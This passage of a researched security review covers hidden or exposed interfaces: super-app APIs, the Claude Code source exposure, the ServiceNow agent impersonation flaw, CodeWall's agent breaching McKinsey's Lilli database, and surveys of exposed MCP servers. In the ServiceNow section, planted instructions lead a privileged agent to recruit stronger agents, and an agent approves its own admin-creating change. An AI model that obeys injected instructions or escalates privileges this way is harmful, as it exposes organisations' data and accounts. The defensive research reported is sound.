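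Some phone app vendors also keep powerful functions for their own software. *Uncovering and Exploiting Hidden APIs in Mobile Super Apps* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2023) examines apps such as WeChat that let other companies run small programs, called miniapps, inside them. The vendor publishes a list of functions that miniapps can call, but its own miniapps also use unlisted functions. The researchers built APIScope to find these unlisted functions in the 2021 Android versions of WeChat, WeCom, QQ, Baidu and TikTok.

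APIScope first finds features that the code of the documented functions shares, such as the types of input they take. Any other function with all of these features becomes a candidate. (EAGLEYE later applied a similar idea to firmware.) The tool then calls each candidate as a third-party miniapp would and sorts the candidates by the reply. A permission error means that the function exists but the app checks who is calling. If the call succeeds, there is no such check. A different error message means that the candidate isn't a callable function.

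| Result of the call | Candidates |
|---|---|
| The function ran | 1,625 |
| The app refused permission | 180 |
| Not a callable function | 24 |
| Total | 1,829 |

About 90% of the 1,805 undocumented functions were open to any miniapp. Two of WeChat's undocumented functions could open any web address, but the app blocked outsiders from using one and allowed them to use the other.

The total probably counts many functions twice, because Tencent makes both WeChat and WeCom, and the two apps' functions fall into categories in almost the same numbers. Some functions that APIScope counted as hidden in the 2021 WeChat app may also have been documented since. The researchers gave the tool a list of 590 public functions for WeChat, but they cite Chinese documentation with 975 functions and an English version with 570, both consulted in late 2022. Wang and colleagues checked the WeChat results by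 hand and found no false alarms, but like the firmware researchers, they had no complete list of functions, so they could not count what they had missed.

Most of the open functions also seem fairly harmless. The researchers monitored which ones used sensitive parts of the phone, such as its network connection, storage or camera, and found 157 across the five apps. They treat this as a minimum, because a function may use these resources only when it gets certain inputs. In tests on their own accounts and devices, they took screenshots and installed software through hidden functions.

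The five apps' vendors were more receptive than Perplexity. All of them acknowledged the findings, according to the researchers. Tencent confirmed four vulnerabilities, one of high severity, fixed all four and paid rewards. TikTok had also been fixed by the time of the paper, but Baidu had not.

In APIScope's terms, Comet's interface would count as checked, because only certain callers could use it. SquareX got past the check by impersonating one of them. A super app's vendor can add the missing permission check, but a browser vendor in Perplexity's position already has a check, so it has to make the trusted caller harder to impersonate or ask the user for consent whenever the function runs.

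The study also shows that undocumented functions aren't always secret. Of 267,359 WeChat miniapps from outside developers, almost 30% contained calls to undocumented functions. The most common, found in 40,091 miniapps, was a payment function that Tencent shares with selected partners. Another 17,140 contained calls to a function that Tencent had already blocked, so those calls no longer did anything.

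### Claude Code's source becomes readable

Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Its language model runs on a server, while the host program, or harness, runs on the user's machine and limits what the agent does.

Companies usually release programs like Claude Code in a compressed form that is hard to read. A source map links the compressed code back to the original, which helps developers find errors. *Inside Claude Code*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that on 30 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 with its source map. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the source on Anthropic's cloud storage, which Chaofan Shou quickly discovered. The Hacker News (2026) reports a total of more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic withdrew the version,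 but by then people had made thousands of copies.

Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the files also did not include the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. The exposure was the second of its kind, after an early version of Claude Code revealed its source code in February 2025.

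Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the 2026 exposure, Axios notes, so they already knew something about how the released product worked. The readable source showed much more clearly what Anthropic had built but not released. Axios, citing an Anthropic spokesperson, described dozens of feature flags (switches that developers use to include or leave out a function) for abilities that appeared to be finished. One would let Claude review its latest session and carry lessons over to later conversations. Another would keep an assistant working in the background while the user was idle. A third let users control Claude from a phone or another browser, but Anthropic had already released that feature, so even a complete list of flags would not be a reliable list of unreleased features.

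### Why a switched-off function is not access

People may describe a function in software as "hidden" when it is in any of several states. These states differ in what it would take to make the function run.

| State of the function | In the source code? | In the installed program? | What it would take to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed when the developer builds the release | Yes | No | A different version from the vendor |
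| Switched off by a setting on the user's computer | Yes | Yes | A change to the setting |
| Switched off from the vendor's server | Yes | Yes | A change by the vendor, perhaps without a new version |
| Switched on but undocumented | Yes | Yes | A request from a caller that the program accepts |

Only the last state is clearly undocumented access. The second is borderline, because a user or another program on the computer may be able to change the setting.

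Most of Claude Code's unreleased features seem to have been removed before the program reached customers. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a developer's analysis of the exposed source, counts 89 feature flags and explains that they take effect when Anthropic builds the program. If a flag is off, the build tool deletes the code behind it. The exposed source came from before this step, so readers could see features that were missing from customers' copies and that customers could not have turned on with any setting.

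This is one developer's analysis, and Anthropic's statements to the press don't explain how the switches work. If it is correct, the exposure revealed much about Anthropic's plans but very little undocumented access. A company using Claude Code would not have needed to add 89 abilities to its inventory, though it might reasonably have expected some of them in later versions and planned to review the agent again when they appeared.

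Comet's interface was in the last state when SquareX tested it. Perplexity's update then seems to have moved it to one of the middle two. A message that local MCP "is not enabled" suggests, but doesn't prove, that at least some of the code was still there. SquareX's head of research told Help Net Security that he hoped Perplexity would not silently turn the interface on again. That possibility matters to users as much as the original finding, because a reviewer who tested Comet just after the update would have found nothing and might have found the interface active again later.

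### What researchers can't see from the user's computer

For *Perplexity Comet*, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs took the Comet browser apart and found three built-in extensions, which update from Perplexity's own servers instead of Google's public extension store. One declares no permissions and only supplies files for the user interface, which may be why SquareX counted two. The researchers could list the actions that the browser carries out for the agent, including opening tabs, reading pages, filling in forms and performing sequences of clicks and keystrokes. They also found that the agent can't open the browser's internal settings pages or use a web address to read local files, and that both Perplexity and the user can block further sites.

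Their undated article does not mention the interface for running local programs. They may have examined a version in which it was disabled, or concentrated on how the agent handles web pages. Either way, someone who relied on this careful inspection alone would not have learned that Comet ever had the interface.

They could not examine other parts of Comet. The model runs on Perplexity's servers, which plan each task and send commands to the browser. The panel where the user talks to the assistant is a page on Perplexity's website, so Perplexity can change it without updating the browser. Inspecting the browser can reveal which commands it accepts, but not how the servers choose among them. A tool that runs entirely on the servers may leave no trace in the browser's code.

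The exposed Claude Code source has a similar limit. The code on a user's machine can contain the address of an internal interface, but checks on Anthropic's servers determine whether that interface would accept a stranger's request. Paz told Nolan that he was less worried about direct access to Anthropic's models than that the code could reveal non-public details, such as internal interfaces, which might help skilled attackers work around safeguards.

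## Internal interfaces reachable from outside: ServiceNow and McKinsey's Lilli

An internal interface does little harm if the server blocks outsiders, but two company platforms failed to do this. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for support tickets, staff requests and other internal work. A researcher showed that an outsider could run AI agents there under an employee's name, using the employee's email address and a password that was the same on every customer's system. Lilli is an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff. A security start-up reported that 22 of Lilli's endpoints required no login, and that one of them could be used to reach the platform's main database.

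### An old chat endpoint

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security products for ServiceNow, published a detailed account of the ServiceNow flaw in January 2026. The account begins with Virtual Agent, which is a conventional chatbot despite its name. Virtual Agent matches each message to a "topic", a workflow such as resetting a password or filing a ticket, and can follow only the steps a developer has defined.

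Companies can connect this chatbot to Slack, Microsoft Teams and other services, so that employees can order hardware or ask for help without logging in to ServiceNow. All these services send their messages to one endpoint, where ServiceNow must determine whether a message comes from an approved service and which employee wrote it. A service can authenticate with a fixed password. ServiceNow can then link the writer to an employee's account, which gives the conversation that employee's permissions.

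When ServiceNow added AI agents, it set up new connections on its chatbot's existing endpoint so that other companies' agents could contact its own. Both checks on these connections were weak. Every customer's system had the same password. To link to an account, a sender only had to give the account's email address, which identifies the account but doesn't show that the sender owns it. ServiceNow didn't require a second proof, such as a code from a phone.

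### What agents added to the risk

Costello judged the risk from these two weaknesses alone to be "relatively minimal". At most, an impersonator could pass a message to a human support worker under a colleague's name and hope the worker would act on it. Any reply went to a preset address that the impersonator did not control.

The way ServiceNow connected its agents increased the risk. It built a newer interface for outside agents that required a ServiceNow account. After login, this interface rewrote each request in the chatbot's format and placed it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic started the agent. The old endpoint fed the same queue, so an impersonator could use it to start an agent without going through the newer interface's login.

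ServiceNow had restricted customers' view of this topic, so administrators who tried to open it in the usual design tool got an error. Costello had to piece together how it worked from raw code, parts of which he could not read. An agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user had the necessary permissions. According to Costello, people generally believed that an administrator first had to deploy it to a suitable chat channel. An administrator who listed only the deployed agents would have missed some that could run.

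ServiceNow also supplied customers with example agents, one of which had a tool for creating records in any table of the database. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, so an agent with that tool can create an administrator, as it did in Costello's test. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer from the same conversation, so the impersonator could also approve the change.

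The endpoint was older than the agents, but the weak checks were not. AppOmni dates the new connections to version 5.0.24 of the agents application. A security review of the chat endpoint before then could have been right to call it a minor risk, and the endpoint's address would not have changed when that stopped being true. Before, the chatbot's fixed topics limited the damage a false message could do. Afterwards, the limit depended on the agents' tools and the impersonated employee's permissions.

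### ServiceNow's fix and who needed it

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared passwords and removing the example agent, and emailed its customers. On 12 January 2026, ServiceNow published a security advisory and the flaw appeared in the public CVE database as MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In that entry, ServiceNow says that someone without a login could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow does not explain there how an attacker could reach the agents this way.

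ServiceNow hosts the software for most of its customers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the October update reached the majority of hosted systems, and according to the CVE entry, ServiceNow also provided updates for hosted customers with "unique configurations". AppOmni therefore oversimplified slightly when it told hosted customers that they didn't need to do anything. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update.

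The sources differ on the first affected version of the agents application. AppOmni gives 5.0.24, ServiceNow's entry gives 5.0.26, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) lists all versions before the fixed ones. This matters little to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, because the sources list the same fixed versions: 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of the agents application, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the chat interface.

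None of these sources gives the number of customers at risk. AppOmni says that "nearly half" of its own Fortune 100 customers use the two applications. That figure covers only AppOmni's customers, not the whole Fortune 100, and doesn't show how many of them were running an affected version. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, in a report that promotes its product for monitoring ServiceNow agents. The technical findings deserve more trust than this ranking, because ServiceNow fixed the flaw and credited Costello with finding it.

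ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. In a note added to the CVE entry two days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation.

AppOmni warns that the fix closed one route, but customers could recreate the conditions for another by building an agent as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed or by connecting an outside service with equally weak account linking. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity to link accounts, reviewing each agent before it goes live, and regularly searching for agents that nobody uses. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

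ServiceNow responded differently to related research by AppOmni on a feature, on by default, that lets agents find and recruit one another. AppOmni showed that a user with few privileges could plant instructions in data that a more privileged colleague's agent would later read, and that this agent could then recruit more powerful agents. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow called the behaviour an intentional design choice and updated its documentation. Customers could now read about the feature and change the settings, but the update itself did not restrict any agent.

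ServiceNow had another endpoint problem in June 2026, and this time outsiders got data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an endpoint let people without a login query tables belonging to some customers. ServiceNow detected activity from 2 June and restricted the endpoint to logged-in users on 5 June. It had received a similar report through its bug bounty programme on 22 April, 44 days before the fix, compared with 7 days for AppOmni's report. Some of the activity may have been testing, since customers' own bug bounty programmes received reports of the flaw on 3 and 4 June. ServiceNow said the incident "was not broad" but did not say how many customers were affected.

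### Lilli's public list of endpoints

McKinsey built the first version of Lilli in about five weeks in 2023 and opened it to all employees by that October, according to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*. Consultants use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's past research.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026, describes what happened when CodeWall directed its own AI agent at Lilli. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and the post ends by inviting companies to get in touch. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was the company's only employee.

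CodeWall's agent found Lilli's endpoints in public technical documentation, which covered more than 200 of them. Most required a login, but 22 did not. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to a database and had a well-known type of flaw that lets an outsider's input change the commands sent to the database. CodeWall says that its agent had "full read and write access to the entire production database" within two hours.

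Price told The Stack that the work cost $20 in model usage, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also tried a widely used free scanner, which didn't find the flaw. McKinsey has not confirmed in its public statement that earlier tests missed it. Lilli had been in use for more than two years, but that doesn't establish how long this endpoint had been open or when the flaw first appeared.

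CodeWall also says that no human was involved and that its agent suggested McKinsey as a target. But Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations that had public guidelines for reporting security flaws and met a few other criteria. He had therefore narrowed the choice of target, though the agent may well have done the technical work alone.

### How much of Lilli's data was exposed

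CodeWall's post gives many large numbers. McKinsey's statement gives none, so the company has neither confirmed nor denied them.

| Item | CodeWall's figure | Comparison with other information |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints in the public documentation | More than 200 | No figure from McKinsey |
| Endpoints without a login | 22 | No figure from McKinsey |
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | High for the usage CodeWall reports, but possible |
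| Files | 728,000 | File names only, according to the Financial Times |
| User accounts | 57,000 | More than the 43,000 or so employees CodeWall mentions |
| AI assistants | 384,000 | No figure from McKinsey |
| Workspaces | 94,000 | No figure from McKinsey |
| Passages of text in the search system | 3.68 million | No figure from McKinsey |
| Model configurations, including instructions | 95 | The Stack quotes an outside expert who calls them 95 writable prompts, which goes further than CodeWall |

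CodeWall's figure of more than 500,000 prompts a month allows a rough check of the 46.5 million messages. Over the 29 months from October 2023 to February 2026, that rate would produce 14.5 million prompts, or 29 million messages if each prompt had one reply. Since 500,000 is a minimum, 46.5 million is possible. The 57,000 accounts could include former employees, although CodeWall describes them as "every employee on the platform".

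The file count is the clearest example of a number that could be mistaken for proof of access. The Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes the 728,000 items as a list of file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the company stored the files themselves elsewhere and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall's post mentions download addresses for the files but doesn't say that its agent opened any. CodeWall told the newspaper that the agent had stopped trying to access files once it discovered the security problems.

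A security commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), argues that the post mixes up data that CodeWall could have reached, data it read and data it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence showing which data it read or copied. The figure of 46.5 million messages could be a row count, which can be obtained from a database without reading any messages.

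In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey says it fixed the vulnerability within hours. It also says its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no sign that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had accessed clients' data or confidential information. The statement doesn't cover whether anyone read employees' data or whether outsiders could have changed anything.

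The two accounts come closest to contradicting each other on search histories. CodeWall says that its agent used a second flaw to read individual employees' searches, which revealed what they were working on. Some of those searches could easily have mentioned a client. But CodeWall also says that it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm each problem. If it read only a few searches and none mentioned a client, the two accounts could both be true. Neither side has published enough to settle this.

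Write access to the database may have been more serious than read access. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that set how the model answers and what it refuses. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have rewritten them to alter the advice consultants received, without touching Lilli's code. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts. It claims that such a change "leaves no log trail", but the commentary notes that this depends on whether the company logs database changes.

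### Dates and permission

CodeWall says its agent found the flaw on 28 February and that CodeWall emailed McKinsey on Sunday, 1 March. On Monday McKinsey's security chief replied, and the company closed the open endpoints, took a development system offline and blocked public access to the documentation. McKinsey's "within hours" timeline fits these dates if it starts when the company confirmed the problem. CodeWall published its post a week later.

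It is less clear that CodeWall had permission to test Lilli. Price told The Stack that his company regarded McKinsey's policy on reporting flaws as explicit authorisation, but according to the commentary, nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems. Some such policies rule out this kind of testing. NCC Group itself sells security testing, yet its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that it is "not an invitation to actively scan" the company's systems.

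McKinsey did not complain about CodeWall in its statement. Price says that McKinsey's staff corrected the post before publication and agreed on the publication date. If so, the published post is less likely to contain a gross error about the endpoints, though the corrections don't mean that McKinsey confirmed every number.

### Documentation and protection are separate

Outsiders could misuse both ServiceNow's internal topic, which was obscure even to the administrators of its customers' systems, and Lilli's endpoints, which were on a public list. Whether an interface is documented does not determine whether unauthorized users can access it.

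| | The check works | The check is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the documentation | Most of Lilli's endpoints, according to CodeWall | Lilli's 22 open endpoints |
| Not in the documentation | The WeChat function that Tencent blocked outside developers from using | ServiceNow's internal topic for starting agents |

The documentation described the 22 endpoints, so strictly speaking they were not undocumented access. The route from one of them into the database was undocumented, because it came from a programming mistake that no manual would list. The firmware researchers' definitions of a hidden interface differ in a similar way, since IoTScope's depends on whether the interface is protected and EAGLEYE's on whether it is documented.

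On 2 March, McKinsey blocked access to the documentation and closed the 22 open endpoints. Blocking the documentation suggests that McKinsey had not meant outsiders to read it, but this alone would have left the endpoints open to anyone who had saved a copy or guessed an address. If McKinsey had only closed the endpoints, attackers could still have found them in the public list but would have had to log in to use them.

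Secrecy gave ServiceNow's customers little protection and made a risk harder for them to notice. Their administrators could not easily inspect the topic that started agents, so they had little reason to suspect that an active agent could run without being deployed. Documenting the topic in the manual would not have fixed the identity check, but it could have prompted some administrators to switch off agents they weren't using.

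Finding the two problems took different methods. CodeWall worked from outside with a public list, while Costello needed to read code inside the platform to learn that the internal topic existed. An internet survey for endpoints that respond without a login could have found Lilli's 22. It could easily have missed ServiceNow's chat endpoint, which required a password, because no single reply would show that every customer had the same password.

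## Counting MCP servers open to the internet

The ServiceNow and Lilli findings each concern one company's system, so they don't show how common such openings are. Security companies and academic researchers have tried to find out by searching the internet for MCP servers. Their totals range from 492 to more than 21,000, largely because they counted different things. *Exposed by Design*, by the independent researcher Padilla, covers only 640 servers but goes further than most of the other surveys. Padilla connected to the servers, read their tool lists and then sent test requests to many of them.

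### From candidate addresses to 68 reports

MCP servers don't use a predictable port, and no single directory lists them all, so Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven public sources. These included GitHub, software libraries, MCP server directories, the public log of website security certificates, and companies such as Censys and Shodan, which continually scan the internet and let others search the results.

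Most candidates were offline or were not MCP servers. Padilla's scanning program sent each one the opening message of an MCP session and counted it as an MCP server only if the reply followed the protocol. The program also recorded each server's tools and scored its apparent risk from signs such as the tools' names. Padilla ran the program four times in July 2026.

| Date of run | Candidates | Confirmed servers | Rated critical | Tools open to anyone, with no credential |
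|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 17 | Not recorded |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 41 | 106 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 35 | Not recorded |

Some servers appeared in several runs, so the number of different servers was 640. A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them. The other 226 rejected Corvus's messages, sent replies it could not use, or went offline before it could test them. Of Corvus's 34 checks, 13 only examine what a server declares about itself. The other 21 send requests and look for signs of a flaw in the reply, such as an unusual delay. Padilla left out the checks that could overload a server.

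Padilla checked the strongest results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities through GitHub, whose advisory system notifies the software's maintainers. When the paper came out, 19 of the reports were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo. One public report concerns a document-search server that let a search change the command sent to its database, the same type of flaw CodeWall reported in Lilli. Another concerns a web-fetching tool that could also reach the internal service where a cloud provider keeps a server's credentials. The maintainers fixed both flaws.

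Most maintainers were individual developers, many without a security contact. Some fixed the problem within a day, others did not reply for weeks, and a few had abandoned software that was still running on the internet.

### What "91.8% without OAuth" means

OAuth is the login standard behind MCP's optional authorisation scheme. Of the 414 servers that Corvus tested, 380 (91.8%) lacked it. Padilla calls these servers "unauthenticated" in the discussion, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed password or key. Far fewer servers, 106 of 464 (about 23%) in the 21 July run, let anyone call their tools without a credential.

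Padilla has some reason to take the larger figure seriously. Fixed tokens on the servers in the advisories were often empty or easy to predict, which gives little more protection than no token. But the paper doesn't count such servers, so it's unclear how far above 23% the share of effectively open servers is.

The sampling method also pushes the 91.8% upwards. Padilla's scanner had no tokens, so servers that follow MCP's authorisation scheme would have refused its opening message, and Corvus would never have tested them. Most of the remaining servers had answered without requiring a token, which helps explain why few of them used OAuth. The 23% has the same bias.

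*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The team searched two scanning services, FOFA and Shodan, and found 28,715 candidates, of which they confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers. Two researchers then reviewed a random 100 of the confirmed servers and found one mistake.

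| Login required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 70% of these servers lack OAuth, which is Padilla's headline measure, but only about 41% are open to anyone. That is still well above Padilla's 23%. The difference may be because Padilla also drew on directories, where developers advertise servers they expect others to use, while scanning services find machines that nobody meant to advertise. Neither study tested this explanation.

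Servers that use OAuth can be insecure too. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Because users connect with many different MCP clients, servers often let an unfamiliar client register itself automatically. The most common flaw, found on 114 of the servers, was that a new client could name any address as the destination for login codes, which could give an attacker access to a user's account. The risk often extends beyond the MCP server, since 81 of the 119 also connect to the user's account on another service.

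The 119 servers are not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues began with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised automatic registration, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. The untestable servers included 316 behind strict company access controls, and these may well be better protected.

This filtering also showed that a server's own declarations can be unreliable. Of the 1,118 servers, 50 advertised automatic registration but returned a "not found" error when the researchers tried it, and 32 advertised OAuth but required no login.

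Zhou and colleagues reported their confirmed findings and obtained nine entries in the CVE database. Padilla incorrectly writes that their study led to no reports to vendors.

### 687 tools that may run commands

Padilla also reports 687 "tool instances" that offer shell execution (running commands on the server's own computer) without a login. This figure is based on the tools' names and descriptions, which don't show whether a tool works or what limits its code imposes. Padilla says any test commands were harmless, but does not report how many of the 687 tools would have run one.

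Padilla describes the servers rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell execution. The last three runs found 17, 41 and 35 of them, which makes at most 93 different servers. The 687 tools therefore average more than seven per server. A server for controlling a whole computer could easily have that many, but the high average may also mean that the search terms matched some tools that do something milder.

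Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a survey from April 2026, also reports the number 687, as its count of services with tools for "system control". Padilla cites Censys for another figure but does not comment on the match, which may be a coincidence. The two figures cannot confirm each other, because the Censys figure counts services among 12,520 and the other counts individual tools on 640 servers.

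Censys also classified servers by their tools' names, and the counts depend heavily on the search terms. Its system-control category includes process management and remote desktop functions. When Censys searched only for names that plainly refer to running a command, it found roughly 90 servers.

### Servers that disappear within three days

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers on 24 July. Padilla suggests ordinary reasons: developers' laptops going offline, hosted demonstrations restarting, and automated tests that start a server and then remove it.

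The earlier runs also suggest high turnover. The last two runs together found 489 different servers, so 151 of the 640 appeared only in the first two runs. The first two runs found at most 212 servers, so at least 7 in 10 of those were missing from both later runs.

Some of this turnover may come from the scanner. Between the second and third runs, the number of candidates rose by 13% while the number of confirmed servers more than tripled. That many servers are unlikely to have gone online in three days, so the scanner had probably become better at reaching or recognising them. Technical changes like this can also lower the count, and a server that fails to answer once may be back an hour later.

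The abstract treats the 41.6% as a sign of "rapid deployment cycles without security review". The figure supports the claim of rapid deployment but not the claim of missing review, because a company could review its server software carefully and still start and stop copies of it many times a day.

Servers rated critical disappeared less often than the rest. By 24 July, 9 of the 41 critical servers (22%) had gone, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla describes the nine in one passage as fixed or taken out of service, but later acknowledges that a disappearance doesn't show that anyone fixed the server. The same software may reappear at a new address with the same flaw.

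Turnover on this scale makes it hard for researchers to warn owners, because a server may be gone before its owner reads the message. It also limits what a company can learn from a single scan of its own addresses, since a developer could put a new server online two days later.

### How reliable the flaw counts are

Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. A suspicious phrase in a tool's description scores below 40, and Corvus leaves such findings out of its main results file. A moderate delay in the reply scores between 40 and 70, while direct confirmation that code ran scores at least 85. Padilla reviewed findings that scored 70 or more. For the serious ones, Padilla also built a demonstration and ran it against the live server.

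Padilla based these thresholds on experience with the tool, and nobody has yet measured how often its individual checks are wrong. Padilla acknowledges this and asks readers to treat the counts for each type of flaw as estimates. For example, the paper lists 38 servers under command injection and 47 under tools with malicious or altered descriptions.

Excluding missing logins, the breakdown assigns servers to flaw categories 275 times, about four times the 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla reported. Much of the difference could arise because one report covers software that may run on several servers, and because many minor findings don't merit a report. Still, the 68 reports are much better evidence than the 275 classifications, because a person checked each report.

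That person was Padilla in every case, and the paper acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias. When the paper came out, outsiders could examine only the 19 public reports. Zhou and colleagues had more people to check their results, and they published their error rate. After checking by hand, they rejected 54 (14%) of the 379 alerts their tool raised about the 119 OAuth servers. The two tools look for different things, so this rate is weak evidence of Corvus's accuracy, but it is a good reason not to rely on unchecked alerts. IoTScope's reports on routers and cameras had an even higher error rate.

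Padilla has released both programs as open source, so other researchers can repeat the work. But they would have to test a different set of servers, since many of the originals are gone.

### Why the totals differ

Other surveys of MCP servers began in 2025. TrendAI reported 492 servers with neither a login nor encryption in July 2025, and 1,467 exposed servers a few months later, according to its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*. The security company Knostic found 1,862. Cruz's *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?* describes a Bitsight survey, about a year after MCP's release, that found roughly 1,000 servers without authorisation. A count of listings in online marketplaces is much larger. The security company OX examined 15,465 indexed MCP servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

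| Survey | Date | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | July 2025 | Servers with no login and no encryption | 492 |
| TrendAI | A few months later | Exposed servers | 1,467 |
| Knostic | Not stated | Servers on the internet | 1,862 |
| Cruz | About a year after MCP's release | Servers with no authorisation | About 1,000 |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Services that answered as MCP | 12,520 |
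| Censys | 6 May 2026 | Servers in its dataset | Over 21,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Live servers, with or without a login | 7,973 |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Servers confirmed in at least one of four runs | 640 |
| The Hacker News | October 2026 | Marketplace listings | 15,465 |

The counts in the table measure different things, so they don't show growth over time. Bitsight left out any server that required a login, while more than half the servers Zhou and colleagues counted required one. Marketplace counts can also include listings with no live server, since OX found some that pointed to expired domains.

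The surveys also searched different places. An MCP server can be at any path on a website, but Bitsight tried only three standard ones. It also tested only addresses that already showed some sign of MCP, because testing all of its hundreds of millions of known web addresses would have taken too long. Padilla's scanner searched many more kinds of source but capped the results from some of them, for example at 500 per query from Censys.

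The count also depends on what counts as one server. Censys found 12,520 services at only 8,758 internet addresses, one of which hosted 177. Another 319 services had identical tools and similar names, each with a different local area code. Someone could reasonably count these as 319 servers or as one project. About 39% of the services responded only to requests that included the right website name, so a survey that tries numerical addresses alone would miss them.

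Even the growth in Censys's own count is weak evidence of growth in MCP. Censys began collecting the data on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 services four days later. By 6 May it had found more than 21,000 servers, which is the source of the figure that Padilla and others cite. Most of the increase probably came from its scanners finding servers that already existed.

A still larger Censys figure covers AI software in general. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the number of servers on which Censys could see AI-related software rose 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The count covers 44 products, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). Nearly 114,000 of the servers ran n8n, which automates workflows and can connect agents to other software. More than 54,000 were control panels for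 OpenClaw, an open-source agent. These two products account for over 60% of the total, so the figure can't be used as a count of MCP servers.

This total also depends on how Censys counts. An earlier preview, Censys (2026), gave about 183,000 addresses for October 2025 and over 294,000 nine months later, across 43 products. The final report covers one more product, but its figure for October 2025 is about 10% lower. Both figures are for the same month, so the difference must come from the counting method. The growth rate barely changed, from 61% in the preview to 63% in the final report, so the trend is more reliable than either total.

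### Open on purpose, fake or unfinished

An MCP server that accepts requests from anyone may be open on purpose. Cruz found several that just let AI applications read a product's public documentation, where requiring a login would get in the way and have little benefit.

Others are decoys (honeypots) that security teams set up to attract and observe attackers. Bitsight's scan found more than 1,100 addresses that looked like MCP servers at first but were almost certainly decoys, slightly more than the real open servers it reported. They all returned the same session number, and attempts to start a session with the ones Bitsight sampled produced no valid data. A less careful survey could have counted them and doubled its total.

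Censys found a more convincing example on 18 machines. The server's name suggested that it belonged to a company's live systems, and it offered what looked like database settings and secret keys. Censys concluded that the data was fake and the server was most likely a decoy or a test.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. Censys adds that a listed tool may not work or may require a token when called. This could help explain why so many of the servers Padilla studied answered the opening message while only 23% let anyone use their tools.

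One server in the selection by Zhou and colleagues gave access to a company's customer database, with more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use but had not added a login. The researchers reported the exposure and obtained a CVE entry.

From outside, this server would have looked much like the demonstrations. A scanner can read a tool's name and description, but it can't determine whether the database behind the tool contains real customers or sample data, or whether the owner knows the server is public. None of the surveys compared servers with the documentation their owners give to users, so the totals don't estimate undocumented access. They show what a server declares to strangers and, in Padilla's study, some of what strangers can do with it.

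The same caution applies to the wider count of AI software. Sabin reports that about 77,000 of the n8n servers ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw. Hinton notes that Censys inferred this from version numbers, and that some of the flaws can be exploited only with particular settings. Censys says that exposure alone doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it.

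The surveys can also miss serious problems because they can't reach servers on private networks, and a scanner without an account usually learns little about the tools behind a login. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, about 59% of the servers required some credential. If undocumented access in agents is mostly behind a login, as it was in the devices that PANGOLIN tested, these surveys will miss most of it.

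### Testing servers without permission

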